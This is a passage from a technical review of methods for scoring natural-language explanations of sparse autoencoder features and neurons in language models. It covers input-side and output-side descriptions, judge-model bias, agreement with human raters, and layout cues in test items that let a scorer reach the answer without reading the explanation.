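Huang and colleagues question whether ordinary language is suitable for explanations. One of GPT-4's explanations, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. Another, "mentions of pizza and related food items", might include other Italian food, pizza ingredients or both, and more than 30% of the explanations contain "related to". If a person had written these explanations, readers could ask what they meant, which they can't do with automatic labels. Researchers could define a stricter kind of English, but readers would need training to understand it, and Huang and colleagues think a programming language might serve better.

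One reply is that a vague explanation can get a low score and then be revised, so the first attempt doesn't have to be precise. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this with DAFI, an agent that revises its explanations for up to ten rounds. DAFI's output score rewards an explanation for covering tokens that the feature promotes and penalises it for covering tokens that the feature suppresses.

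Suppose a feature raises the model's raw scores for "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "table" by 1, and lowers the score for "fierce" by 1.5. The explanation "affectionate words" covers 5 of the 6 points of increase, so it scores 0.83. "Words describing character" might also cover "fierce", which would lower its score by 1.5/6 to 0.58. This gives the agent a reason to choose the narrower wording.

On 100 Gemma features, DAFI's explanations averaged 66.7% on this score, compared with 27.8% for a method that writes one explanation from the promoted tokens without revising it. DAFI had access to its score while revising and used over 150 times as many tokens, so the gap overstates the benefit of revision alone. *NeuronScope* reports smaller gains of about 0.05 to 0.10 from revising explanations of which inputs activate a neuron.

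Revision can only remove an ambiguity that affects the score. If no test text contains a question mark, both readings of "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" score the same, and nothing prompts the explainer to choose between them. Hard negatives help here for the same reason that they expose the flaw in the explanation "the word stop".

Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, take up the suggestion of a formal language. Their notation distinguishes an exact string (a symbol), the forms of a word (a lexeme) and a category of meaning (a field), and can combine them in sequence or as alternatives. The "stop" feature could be written as:

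`([:symbol don't:]|[:symbol won't:])[:symbol stop:]`

This resolves the ambiguity that caused problems for the detection scorer earlier, because "stop" must come directly after "don't" or "won't". It also shows that the description is incomplete, because the feature in that example also fired on "don't ever stop".

The distinction between strings and meanings also matters for claims about a feature's output. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature labelled "references to coffee" that actually responds to and promotes the token "coff". The English label is clear but wrong, and a notation that requires a choice between a string and a category would make the mistake easier to spot.

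Semantic regexes scored about as well as English descriptions on tests of both inputs and outputs. They were also shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two English methods. They don't remove vagueness entirely, because a scorer still has to decide what belongs in a field such as "color". Clearer wording would not have fixed most of the explanations in Huang and colleagues' audit, where precision was only 0.64 even after the researchers had removed the ambiguous sentences.

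## Why input-side and output-side descriptions score differently

An accurate description of what activates a feature can still be wrong about how the feature affects the model's output. SAE training does not require a feature's triggers and effects to share a subject. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, Liu and colleagues found a feature that fires on "tourism" and promotes names such as "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia". The label "holiday destinations" describes its effect well, but a detection scorer that selected texts mentioning places like Malibu would miss many of the texts that activate the feature.

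### Simple effects and simple triggers

Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose effect is easy to explain but whose triggers are not. It comes from the 131,000-feature SAE at layer 32 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B. Raising its value makes the model write words related to reputation, but its detection score is 0.6, well below the median of 0.74 for features from these SAEs. For example, a scorer would get 0.6 if it accepted 25% of the activating texts and 5% of the others.

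The feature fires where a word about reputation is likely to come next, such as after "the recall did lasting damage to the carmaker's" or "among surgeons she enjoys an excellent". These phrases share neither a topic nor a distinctive word, so a scorer has to approximate the computation in Gemma's first 32 layers to recognise where the feature will fire. Describing the feature's effect is easier, because an explainer only has to identify the few words that steering makes more probable each time.

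The low score may mean only that the explainer missed a good input-side description. For example, "places where a word about reputation is likely to come next" accurately describes the feature's inputs. The test snippets often include the words after the activation, so a scorer could sometimes apply this description by looking for "reputation".

Other features have a simple trigger but no simple effect. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, found many candidates in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, using a method that needs no texts, explainer or scorer. It compares a feature's weights with two tables inside the subject model. The embedding table turns each incoming token t into a list of numbers, E(t). The unembedding table has an entry U(t) that converts the final activations into a raw score for t as the next token. If e is the direction that the SAE's encoder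 reads and d is the direction that its decoder writes, then

input match of t = e · E(t)

output match of t = norm(d) · U(t)

where norm is the rescaling that the model applies before it computes raw scores. Tokens with a high input match tend to activate the feature, and the feature tends to promote tokens with a high output match.

Suppose the activations have only two entries, e is (1, 0) and d is (0, 1), and ignore the rescaling. Suppose also that "tourism" is (4, 0) in both tables and "Malibu" is (0, 3) in both. The input match is then 4 for "tourism" and 0 for "Malibu", and the output match is 0 for "tourism" and 3 for "Malibu", so the feature reads "tourism" and writes "Malibu".

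Liu and Deng counted a feature as having a clear pattern on the input or output side if its ten best-matching tokens on that side had similar spellings and embeddings, and a few tokens dominated the matches. In Llama, the share of features with a clear input pattern is very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the network. The share with a clear output pattern starts near zero and exceeds 50% at the last layer. An early feature can therefore respond to a particular word without directly promoting any recognisable group of words.

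The output patterns were checked by switching features off. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing a feature with a clear output pattern changed the raw score of its best-matching token more than removing a similar feature without one.

A feature without a clear output pattern may still do something specific. Some features affect which earlier tokens the model's attention draws on, a role that no list of promoted words could describe. Liu and Deng used the weights to find features that should make a token's attention concentrate on a few targets, then switched them off. The median effect on the next layer's attention was between 43 and 2,161 times that of a matched feature.

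Their criterion for a clear pattern is narrow, though. A feature that promotes "reputation", "prestige" and "esteem" might fail it because the words are spelled differently. The output match also covers only the direct path from the feature to the raw scores, so an early feature can look diffuse when its effect depends on later layers.

### The correlation between fuzzing and intervention scores

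Paulo and colleagues expected some features to have low input-side scores because they are easier to explain by their effects on the output. At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, they found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing scores and intervention scores, which measure how much more probable an explanation becomes given text generated while steering the feature. Many features with poor fuzzing scores had effects that were easy to describe.

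Each feature in this comparison had two explanations, one written from activating texts and one from the tokens that steering promoted. The correlation therefore shows that a feature can be hard to describe on one side and easy on the other. It doesn't show that explanations that do well on one side tend to do poorly on the other, because no explanation was scored on both. The correlation is also slight, so a feature's fuzzing score barely predicts its intervention score.

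The pattern varies with depth. In early layers, intervention scores were uniformly low, so they varied too little to correlate with anything. There was also little correlation at layer 41, the last layer, and Paulo and colleagues found no clear reason why.

The intervention score's baseline may explain part of the negative correlation, since the ordinary text may already show the feature's effect. A feature that fires on texts about cats and promotes words about cats could therefore get a high fuzzing score and a low intervention score even if both of its explanations were correct.

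### The same descriptions on both tests

Gur-Arieh and colleagues made a more direct comparison by giving each description both an input test and an output test. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions from three kinds of evidence:

- **MaxAct** uses the texts that activate the feature most strongly, typically five sentences.
- **VocabProj** (vocabulary projection) uses the output match defined above, and lists the 50 tokens with the highest values and the 50 with the lowest.
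- **TokenChange** steers the feature on 32 random snippets of 32 tokens each. It lists the 20 tokens whose raw scores rise most on average and the 20 whose scores fall most.

MaxAct takes the most computation because it has to search a corpus for activating texts. For all the neurons in Gemma 2 2B, it would take an estimated 140 times as much computation as VocabProj and 390 times as much as TokenChange.

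In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five. The test is lenient toward overly broad descriptions because the prompt asks for inactive sentences that have nothing to do with the description. For example, "the word stop" would probably pass as easily as "stop after don't or won't". But a description of a feature that rarely activates can easily fail, because the two averages are equal if the feature stays at zero on all ten sentences.

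In the output test, a judge model matches the description to one of three sets of steered texts. Each set has 12 texts of up to 25 tokens, made from three openings such as "I think" at four steering settings. Two settings raise the feature's value and two lower it. One feature was described as "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions". When the researchers raised its value, the model wrote about an epidemic of flies in a restaurant and an invasion of worms in a barn. When they lowered it, the model wrote about film releases and software instructions, which gave the judge little help.

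The study covered 12,160 units: SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 Small, and neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Some of the SAEs decompose the residual stream, the vector of activations to which every layer adds its output. Others decompose the output of a layer's MLP, the part of the layer that contains its neurons.

In the main results, for Gemma and the two Llama models, MaxAct did better on the input test, while VocabProj and TokenChange generally did better on the output test. Some gaps were 15 to 30 percentage points. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed in three further sets of features. "Combined evidence" means the explainer saw all three kinds of evidence, and "joined descriptions" means the researchers put the three finished descriptions together.

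| Description | Llama MLP: input | Llama MLP: output | GPT-2 residual: input | GPT-2 residual: output | GPT-2 MLP: input | GPT-2 MLP: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.4 | 49.6 | 44.4 | 44.1 | 39.7 | 34.0 |
| VocabProj | 20.2 | 48.2 | 23.7 | 42.8 | 6.3 | 38.3 |
| TokenChange | 25.4 | 53.1 | 25.4 | 43.4 | 6.1 | 36.5 |
| Combined evidence | 62.7 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 37.1 |
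| Joined descriptions | 39.1 | 55.5 | 42.4 | 46.9 | 24.4 | 37.2 |

MaxAct has a large lead on the input test in all three sets. On the output test, the three basic methods score within five points of one another, and MaxAct narrowly beats VocabProj in two sets. These output scores have 95% margins of error of two to three points, so the output-side advantage of VocabProj and TokenChange doesn't hold for every model and type of feature. For GPT-2's MLP features, every method scores close to the 33% expected from guessing.

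Six graduate students also rated descriptions of 100 Gemma features. They preferred MaxAct for describing inputs, VocabProj for describing outputs, and the combined description for describing both. VocabProj's advantage was smaller than the researchers expected, perhaps because people find it hard to notice small changes across many texts. In a separate check, the judge model matched descriptions to steered texts better than human annotators did.

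### What combining the evidence adds

For Gemma, combining the evidence raised pass rates on both tests by 6 to 10 points over the best single method. The main exception was the Llama Instruct neurons, where Transluce's descriptions, chosen for their high simulation scores, were still the best on the input test.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that evidence about outputs can help on the input test because a longer, more informative description gives Gemini a better chance of including at least one activating token. They think concise descriptions are easier to match to steered texts. But extra information doesn't always help. For Llama's MLP features, the joined descriptions had an input pass rate of 39.1%, compared with 56.4% for MaxAct alone, even though they contain the whole MaxAct description. The input score therefore also depends on how Gemini turns a description into five sentences.

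To see how the two sides relate, the researchers read the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, the output-side description was a more general version of the input-side one, and for another 23, the two described different aspects of the feature that made sense together. The other 13 pairs had no clear relation. One feature fires on text about business and competition, and it promotes words about war. Its two descriptions together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

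Output-side evidence can also reveal inputs that a corpus search misses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma features listed as "dead" in Neuronpedia's data, meaning that no text in the sample activated them. For each feature, Gemini wrote 150 sentences from output-side descriptions, and a program made 1,450 short strings from the tokens that VocabProj and TokenChange listed. Among residual-stream features, 62% activated on at least one of their prompts, compared with 9.1% of MLP features. In 73% of the successful cases, a single listed token after the beginning-of-text token was enough.

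One revived feature had the VocabProj description "gaming, focusing on players, gameplay, and game mechanics". It fired on a line about player agency and branching narratives, and steering it produced sentences about games. The overall success rate is harder to interpret because 1,600 attempts might activate some features by chance. Running the same number of prompts made from another feature's tokens would show how often that happens.

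### Linking the two ends

DAFI, an agent from Liu and colleagues, keeps the two claims separate and adds a third that connects them. For the "tourism" feature, it writes an input hypothesis about tourism, an output hypothesis about destinations and a functional hypothesis that the feature leads from the general topic to particular places. A judge model rates the functional hypothesis from 1 to 5 against the evidence, and the hypothesis passes if it gets a 4 or higher.

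The researchers ran DAFI on 250 features from five layers of Gemma 2 2B. For 215 of them, both the input and the output hypothesis passed. The researchers sorted these into three groups, with help from a language model:

| Relation | Share of the 215 features | Fires on | Promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| Different concepts with a supported link | 63.7% | Currencies | "Somalia", "Iraqi", "Mexican" |
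| No established link | 7.0% | "progress" and related forms | "whilst", "enquiry" |

The 29.3% isn't directly comparable with the 41% of similar pairs in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' sample because the studies used different layers, evidence and definitions. The boundary between the first two groups is also unclear. When two DAFI authors independently classified 40 features, they chose the same group for only 70% of them.

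The authors agreed more closely about whether a functional hypothesis was plausible. They rated the same 40 hypotheses without seeing the judge's scores, and their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the judge's. In more than 92% of cases, each author also agreed with the judge on whether a hypothesis should pass. This agreement supports the judge's scores, although raters from outside the project would provide stronger evidence.

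The test for a plausible link may still be too easy to pass, because a language model can connect most pairs of topics. For example, one accepted hypothesis connects the trigger "alone" with promoted words such as "horrible" and "disgusting". Raising the pass mark for the link from 4 to 5 cut the share of features that passed all three tests from 80% to 16.4%. A good control would pair one feature's triggers with another feature's effects and measure how often the judge accepts a link.

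Separating input-side from output-side claims makes errors in a single label easier to see. Neuronpedia labels one feature "Game balance and nerfs" (a nerf is a change that weakens something in a game). DAFI found that the feature fires on game mechanics in general and promotes "balance" and "nerf". A scorer that took the label as an input-side description could wrongly reject many activating texts, although the label describes the feature's effect on the output quite well.

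### Differences that come from the test

Gemma uses the same table for embedding and unembedding, and the encoder and decoder directions of its SAE features are usually closely aligned, so the input and output matches tend to pick out similar tokens. Liu and colleagues noticed that in Gemma's shallow layers, VocabProj often lists tokens that resemble the feature's triggers. A VocabProj description can then restate the trigger and make the feature's input and output sides look more alike than they are.

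Some of the 41 similar pairs may have arisen this way, although their descriptions also had to pass the output test. The shared table may also explain why a single listed token so often revived a dead feature. In Llama, which has separate tables, the two matches differ much more.

Steering strength may also cause scores to differ. Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated their output test on 800 Gemma features with twice the target KL divergence and got similar results, but the generated text got worse. For example, one feature for buying and downloading products made the model write "purchase" over and over.

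Liu and colleagues found a larger effect with AxBench, a benchmark that rates steered answers for the intended concept, relevance and fluency. Two rules for choosing the steering strength gave average scores of 0.140 and 0.105 on the same set of generated texts. Some of that gap is expected because the first rule chooses the strength that scores best on AxBench's measure.

Low output scores in early layers can also reflect weak explanations. DAFI's first attempts had an average output score of 0.230 at layer 0 and 0.468 at layer 24. After revision, the averages were 0.682 and 0.697, so most of the difference between the layers disappeared. DAFI had access to its scores while revising, which inflates both final averages, but many early features had effects that the first explanations did not describe.

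Finally, all of these tests measure effects that appear quickly. Paulo and colleagues generated at most eight tokens, Gur-Arieh and colleagues at most 25, and DAFI's output score uses changes in the next token's raw scores. If the full-stop neuron in OpenAI's example adds one to a count of sentences, its main effect might be to start a new paragraph a hundred tokens later. A correct description of that effect could fail all three tests.

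## How the judge model shapes the score

Nearly all of these scores rely on a judge model, and changing the judge can change the score even if the explanation, the feature and the test texts stay the same. Some judges use the explanation to perform a task, such as sorting texts or predicting activations, and a program compares their answers with the feature's recorded activations. Others grade the explanation on a rubric, a scale with a written definition for each grade.

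### Performing a task or giving a grade

Templeton and colleagues checked specificity by having a Claude model use a rubric to grade how well the texts that activated a feature matched the proposed concept. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead describes this check as having a model predict activations. The difference matters because a judge that grades texts against a rubric makes different mistakes from one that predicts activations.

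When a judge performs a task, only its answers affect the score, though it may misread the explanation, choose the wrong token, or rely on cues in the layout of the test. A judge using a rubric instead scores the explanation by giving its opinion of it. Suppose this judge sees ten texts in which "don't stop" or "won't stop" activates the feature. The explanation "the word stop" fits all ten and could get the top grade every time. A detection test that included non-activating texts about bus stops would show that the explanation is too broad.

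Rubric results also depend heavily on the pass mark, as they did when DAFI's judge rated the links between features' triggers and effects.

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to explain a feature from its decoder direction alone, and they used judges at two stages. First, a judge graded explanations from Neuronpedia on whether the feature's top-activating texts shared a coherent pattern, whether the explanation was specific, and how consistently the texts supported it. Explanations with high enough grades became either training targets or reference answers for the test. In the test, a judge decided whether each of the model's explanations agreed with its reference.

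The largest version, with 27 billion parameters, agreed with the reference for 52.3% of features that met the training standard and 56.1% of those that met a stricter one. Meng and colleagues warn that agreement doesn't show an explanation is correct, because the references are guesses based on activating texts. For example, the GPT-2 feature with two Neuronpedia explanations has one about continuous actions and one about the word "stop", so a new explanation that agreed with one would fail against the other. If the first judge preferred a certain style of explanation, that preference would affect both the training targets and the references, so the test wouldn't reveal it.

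### Weak judges and low scores

Paulo and colleagues gave the same explanations to three scorers. The table shows the median scores.

| Scorer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

The smallest model gave the lowest scores on all three tests. Claude did better than Llama 70B only on simulation, the hardest task. Claude's detection scores had a slightly lower median and a wider spread, with the middle half between 0.58 and 0.87, compared with 0.63 to 0.85 for Llama 70B. The wider spread would be expected if Claude applied the explanations more faithfully, since that should raise the scores of good explanations and lower those of bad ones, but the summary figures can't confirm that it did.

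The size of the drop for Llama 8B is uncertain. Paulo and colleagues report the same fuzzing and detection figures, including quartiles, for Llama 8B as a scorer and, in another table, for explanations written by Llama 8B. The model may have both written and scored the explanations in one run, or one set of figures may be in the wrong table. All three models date from 2024, so the gaps between current models may be different.

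A little algebra shows how a weak judge lowers a score. Let B be the balanced accuracy that an explanation would get from a judge that always applied it correctly. If the real judge gives the opposite answer on a random share e of the items, the expected score is

score = 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(B − 0.5)

An explanation with B = 0.90 scores 0.82 if the judge slips on 10% of items, and 0.74 if it slips on 20%. A score of 0.74 could therefore mean a good explanation with a judge that often slips, or a mediocre explanation with one that never does. Random slips shrink the differences between explanations but don't change their expected order.

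If the judge makes more mistakes with some wordings than with others, a less accurate explanation can outscore a more accurate one. Suppose three of the ten non-activating texts in a test contain a plain "stop". With no judge mistakes, "the word stop" would score B = 0.85 and "stop after don't or won't" would score B = 1. If the judge misapplies the first explanation, which is easier to apply, on 5% of items and the second on 20%, the scores become 0.815 and 0.80.

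This seems to have happened with Parkhamchuk and Payne's "so far" feature, where their scorer did far better with the explanation that named one phrase than with the one that covered three. A researcher can check by having a stronger model or a person apply both explanations to the same texts.

Researchers can't always use the strongest judge. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) follows OpenAI's simulation method but, like Lee and colleagues, uses a GPT-3.5 model as the simulator because GPT-4's token probabilities were unavailable. GPT-4 still wrote the explanations. The resulting scores aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's, even though they have the same name and formula.

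### Possible biases

Studies of language models as judges, many of which had the models compare chatbot answers, have reported that judges prefer longer answers, answers in a particular position, and their own writing. Similar biases may affect explanation scores, but these studies don't show how large the effects would be. A detection judge uses an explanation to answer questions about texts rather than choosing between two explanations, so a preference for one explanation can affect the score only by changing those answers.

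In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote each explanation from the ten texts that most strongly activated a feature, then used the explanation to classify ten other texts, five of which activated the feature. When the same model writes and judges an explanation, it may interpret a vague phrase the same way both times. For example, it might take "related to food" to mean recipes but not restaurants, and the explanation would then score higher than it would with a different judge.

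A comparison by Paulo and colleagues, who usually used Llama 70B as the scorer, gives some indirect evidence on whether a judge prefers its own explanations. Llama's explanations had median scores of 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, compared with 0.75 on both for Claude's and 0.75 and 0.74 for those written by people. On simulation, the human explanations did best, at 0.36, compared with 0.29 for Llama's. These scores show no sign of a large preference. A small one could still be hidden if Claude's explanations were slightly better and Llama's preference for its own cancelled the difference. The human explanations also covered only 100 features.

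**Length and generality.** In the "so far" case, the scorer did worse with the longer explanation, contrary to the usual preference for long answers. A rubric judge might still reward extra detail because it makes an explanation look thorough. Paulo and colleagues' scores don't directly account for length, although they think shorter explanations are generally more useful and plan to include length in later measures. When the non-activating texts are random, general explanations can score well even if the judge is unbiased.

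Paulo and colleagues' program shuffles the five snippets in each batch, so a judge that favours the first or last snippet mostly adds noise to the score. A judge may also tend to label each batch as a mix of right and wrong items, but with 100 of each, about 6% of random batches contain only one kind. The fuzzing prompt has a warning that all, none or some of the examples may be correct, but the detection prompt does not.

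A judge's answers may reflect expectations about what a feature means, or a general tendency to agree. In EleutherAI's first fuzzing test, Llama 3 70B failed to reject randomly placed marks, which is direct evidence of a tendency to say yes, at least in one model on a hard task.

A rubric leaves more room for charitable readings because the judge sees the explanation and the evidence together. People also read explanations charitably when they can see the evidence. Lee and colleagues' raters could see the neurons' activations, and they gave high grades to the kind of explanation that scored poorly on simulation.

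### Swapping roles and hiding names

One way to avoid self-preference is to have two models score each other's explanations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B. They studied language models in which a few unusually large activations put most of the variance along one direction. An ordinary SAE uses many features to reconstruct that direction, and these features differ between training runs. They removed the direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards, then tested whether the 100 features with the largest ablation effects had become easier to explain.

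The table gives the mean AUROC for one subject model, Pythia-1.4B, on activating texts and random non-activating ones.

| Explainer | Scorer | Ordinary SAE | Direction removed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.551 | 0.732 | 0.181 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.669 | 0.743 | 0.074 |

Scores improved with both pairs, so the improvement doesn't depend on one particular scorer. But the gain is more than twice as large with Mistral as the scorer, and a study that used only that pair would have overstated how certain the size of the gain was. The top features' scores also rose in both directions for GPT-2, two other Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B. They fell for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, two of the models where Delisle and Tan had found the problem milder or absent.

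The swap changes the explainer and the scorer together, so it can't show which of them caused the difference. It also avoids self-preference without measuring it. To measure it, each model would have to score both its own explanations and the other's, as in this made-up example:

| | Qwen scores | Mistral scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen explains | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Mistral explains | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The two same-model scores average 0.74 and the two cross-model scores average 0.71, so the estimated self-preference is 0.03. If one model wrote better explanations or scored more accurately, both averages would rise equally and the difference between them would not change.

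Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, used other safeguards to compare SAEs that encode single tokens with SAEs that encode the average activation of a whole passage. For each type of SAE, they fixed 1,000 explanations before the test. A judge then applied each one to four active and four inactive contexts of 128 tokens. The judge ran at temperature zero, which largely removes random variation in its answers. If r₊ is the share of active contexts that it accepts and r₋ the share of inactive ones that it rejects, the feature's score is their harmonic mean:

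2r₊r₋ / (r₊ + r₋)

A judge that always answers yes scores zero, because r₋ is zero, whereas balanced accuracy would give it 0.5. With four contexts of each kind, a judge that answered by coin toss would average about 0.43 on this measure, not 0.5. The score for a meaningless explanation thus depends on how the judge answers when it is uncertain. A control with shuffled explanations would measure that score for a particular judge.

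Wang and colleagues also counted how many features represented high-level concepts. They gave the judge ten strongly activating contexts for each of 1,000 random features from each SAE, but withheld the SAE's name and the size of the activations. A feature passed if at least six of the ten contexts shared a stable concept or function that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. In one type of passage-level SAE, 34.8% of features passed, compared with 17.2% in a standard token-level SAE.

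Because the judge sees neither the method names nor the explanations, it can't favor a method by name or be influenced by an explanation's wording. The result still depends on what the judge counts as a "high-level" concept. Repeating the count with the names visible would show how much hiding them changed the result.

Paulo and Belrose's intruder test also does not use an explanation. They have added it to delphi, so researchers can run it alongside the usual scores. A weak judge can still fail to spot the intruder.

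### Agreement with people

OpenAI found that people preferred high-scoring explanations, an early check on whether a model can stand in for human readers. Paulo and colleagues ran a more detailed check by asking people to grade 81 explanations against 700 texts in total, with at least five texts per feature. The four grades were "not related to the text", "vaguely related", "incomplete" but present in the text, and "describes the activation of the tokens". The researchers averaged the grades for each feature and compared them with its automatic scores.

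| Score | Spearman correlation with human grades |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

With 81 explanations, the 95% interval is roughly 0.55 to 0.79 for fuzzing and 0.42 to 0.72 for detection. The order of the top three methods is therefore uncertain, but fuzzing scores clearly agree with human judgments better than embedding scores do.

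Human grades vary too, which lowers all of these correlations. If a second group's average grades correlated with the first group's at 0.8, the estimated correlation between fuzzing and perfectly reliable grades would be 0.69 / √0.8, or about 0.77.

The wording of the rubric may have raised fuzzing's agreement with the grades, since the top grade requires an explanation to describe the activating tokens, which is what fuzzing tests. The grades also seem designed for texts that activate the feature. If people saw only such texts, they too would give "the word stop" the top grade every time. Fuzzing against random negatives rarely penalises that explanation, so some of the agreement may arise because both methods fail to penalise explanations that are too broad.

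### When the human ratings are noisy

Oikarinen and colleagues' crowdsourcing study of image neurons avoids this weakness. Workers marked which images contained the concept, without judging the explanation, and the researchers computed the correlation between these labels and the neuron's activations across the whole dataset. Labelling all 50,000 images three times would have cost about $600 for each explanation. Importance sampling and a better way of combining ratings reduced this to $0.72, with two workers labelling each of 90 images.

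The researchers tested five explanation methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. They had already scored the same methods automatically, using the image-and-text model SigLIP to determine which images contained each concept. The table compares the average correlations.

| Method | ResNet-50: SigLIP | ResNet-50: people | ViT: SigLIP | ViT: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
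| Linear Explanations | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| INVERT | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| MAIA | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that the ranking of the methods is stable and that SigLIP is a reliable evaluator. The two rankings are identical for ViT. For ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect moves from fourth place to second, but the margins of error are wide enough that this could be chance.

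Linear Explanations has an advantage when SigLIP is the judge, because the tested version also used SigLIP's labels to choose its explanations. Its lead over CLIP-Dissect on ViT shrinks from 0.11 with SigLIP as the judge to 0.03 with people. Noisy labels would shrink any lead, so the drop doesn't prove bias. But when the researchers reran the study with three workers and 180 images per explanation, the lead was statistically significant only when they combined the human ratings with SigLIP's estimates. With human ratings alone, the p-values were 0.06 for ResNet-50 and 0.43 for ViT. A judge related to one of the methods can therefore make a small lead look statistically significant, even when its estimates are combined with human ratings.

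Human ratings are also an imperfect standard. In the rerun, the workers' agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was only 0.19 for ViT and 0.27 for ResNet-50. Some of the disagreement came from vague explanations. In a smaller test with clear concepts, workers reached 0.40 and three of the researchers reached 0.77, so careful raters can agree much more closely. Workers without specialist knowledge may also favour simple explanations over correct technical ones.

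In that smaller test, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per neuron, which would cost $3.20 at the study's rates. Combining human ratings with SigLIP worked best between 100 and 1,000 ratings, and human ratings alone worked best above 1,000. The concepts were familiar categories such as lizards, which image models recognise well, so a judge scoring explanations of obscure features may be only as accurate as a far smaller number of human ratings.

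A capable model can replace a large group of casual raters in sorting good explanations from bad ones, provided it handles the concepts involved reliably. There is much weaker evidence that it can be trusted to choose between two similar explanations, especially if it is related to the model that wrote one of them. In those cases, a few careful readers applying both explanations to the same texts, including near misses, would be a better test than another thousand model scores.

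## Test items that give the answer away

A judge can score well without using the explanation if the test items reveal the answers. Researchers found this problem in language tests before anyone scored neuron explanations. In SNLI, which Hase and colleagues used, a model has to choose one of three logical relations between a premise and a hypothesis. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled a large share of the items correctly because the crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses had left patterns in their wording. A stronger hypothesis-only classifier in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) was right 70.1% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing.

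In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, a 2026 preprint, Xupeng Chen looked for the same weakness in tests of explanations. He used explanation-free rules, which read neither the explanation nor the text and answer only from an item's layout: where its tokens sit, which are marked, and which excerpt each belongs to. He found three cues that such rules can use.

### Activation peaks at the centre

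Chen took 500 random features of one GPT-2 Small SAE. Neuronpedia stores 1,001 fuzzing runs for these features. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B each scored 500 of the runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored one. The stored runs typically contain 20 activating texts and five non-activating ones, although Neuronpedia describes 100 of each. When a run has only five non-activating texts, misjudging one of them lowers balanced accuracy by 0.1.

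Most of the texts are 17 tokens long, and Neuronpedia's program cut each activating text around the token where the feature fires most strongly. The peak is therefore on the ninth token, in the centre, in 91.3% of the activating texts. Correct marks nearly always include that token, and wrong marks rarely do. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the model scorers. The rule did better than Gemini on 312 runs and worse on 59, and better than Llama on 437 and worse on 23.

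The same cropping would also inflate a simulation score. Suppose a feature fires at equal strength on the ninth token of 20 texts and doesn't fire in five others. A centre rule, which predicts 1 on the ninth token of every text and 0 elsewhere, correctly predicts all 20 firings and is wrong on five of the other 405 tokens. Its correlation with the true activations is 0.89. Real features also fire on other tokens and at varying strengths, but the rule still averaged 0.732 on the 500 features. On a smaller set of these snippets, the rule scored 0.720, while Llama 3.1 8B, using OpenAI's all-at-once method, scored 0.386.

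Neuronpedia's newer runs for Gemma 2 2B don't have this cue. Their texts are 127 tokens long, the peak can be anywhere in the text, and the centre rule had a balanced accuracy of only 0.552.

### Wrong marks in the same places

The number of marked tokens is a second cue in fuzzing, because non-activating texts get more marks on average than activating ones. Neuronpedia says that non-activating texts have random tokens highlighted "with the same proportion" as activating ones, but the proportions differ in the code that Chen examined. In an activating text, the program marks only tokens with at least 30% of the text's highest activation. In a non-activating text, it marks as many tokens as the average number of active tokens in the activating texts, rounded up. This average includes tokens that are only weakly active. The non-activating GPT-2 texts therefore have 3.6 marks on average, compared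 with 1.9 on the activating ones. For Gemma, the averages are 19.9 and 9.2.

The program also resets its random-number generator to the same starting value each time, so the wrong marks fall in the same places in text after text.

EleutherAI's delphi library has a similar fault. By default, it no longer centres the 32-token texts, but always marks the 25th token of a non-activating text. Only 4.3% of activating texts have a mark there. The table compares rules based on the position of the marks with rules based on their number. The second kind answers "yes" unless a text has exactly as many marks as the non-activating texts.

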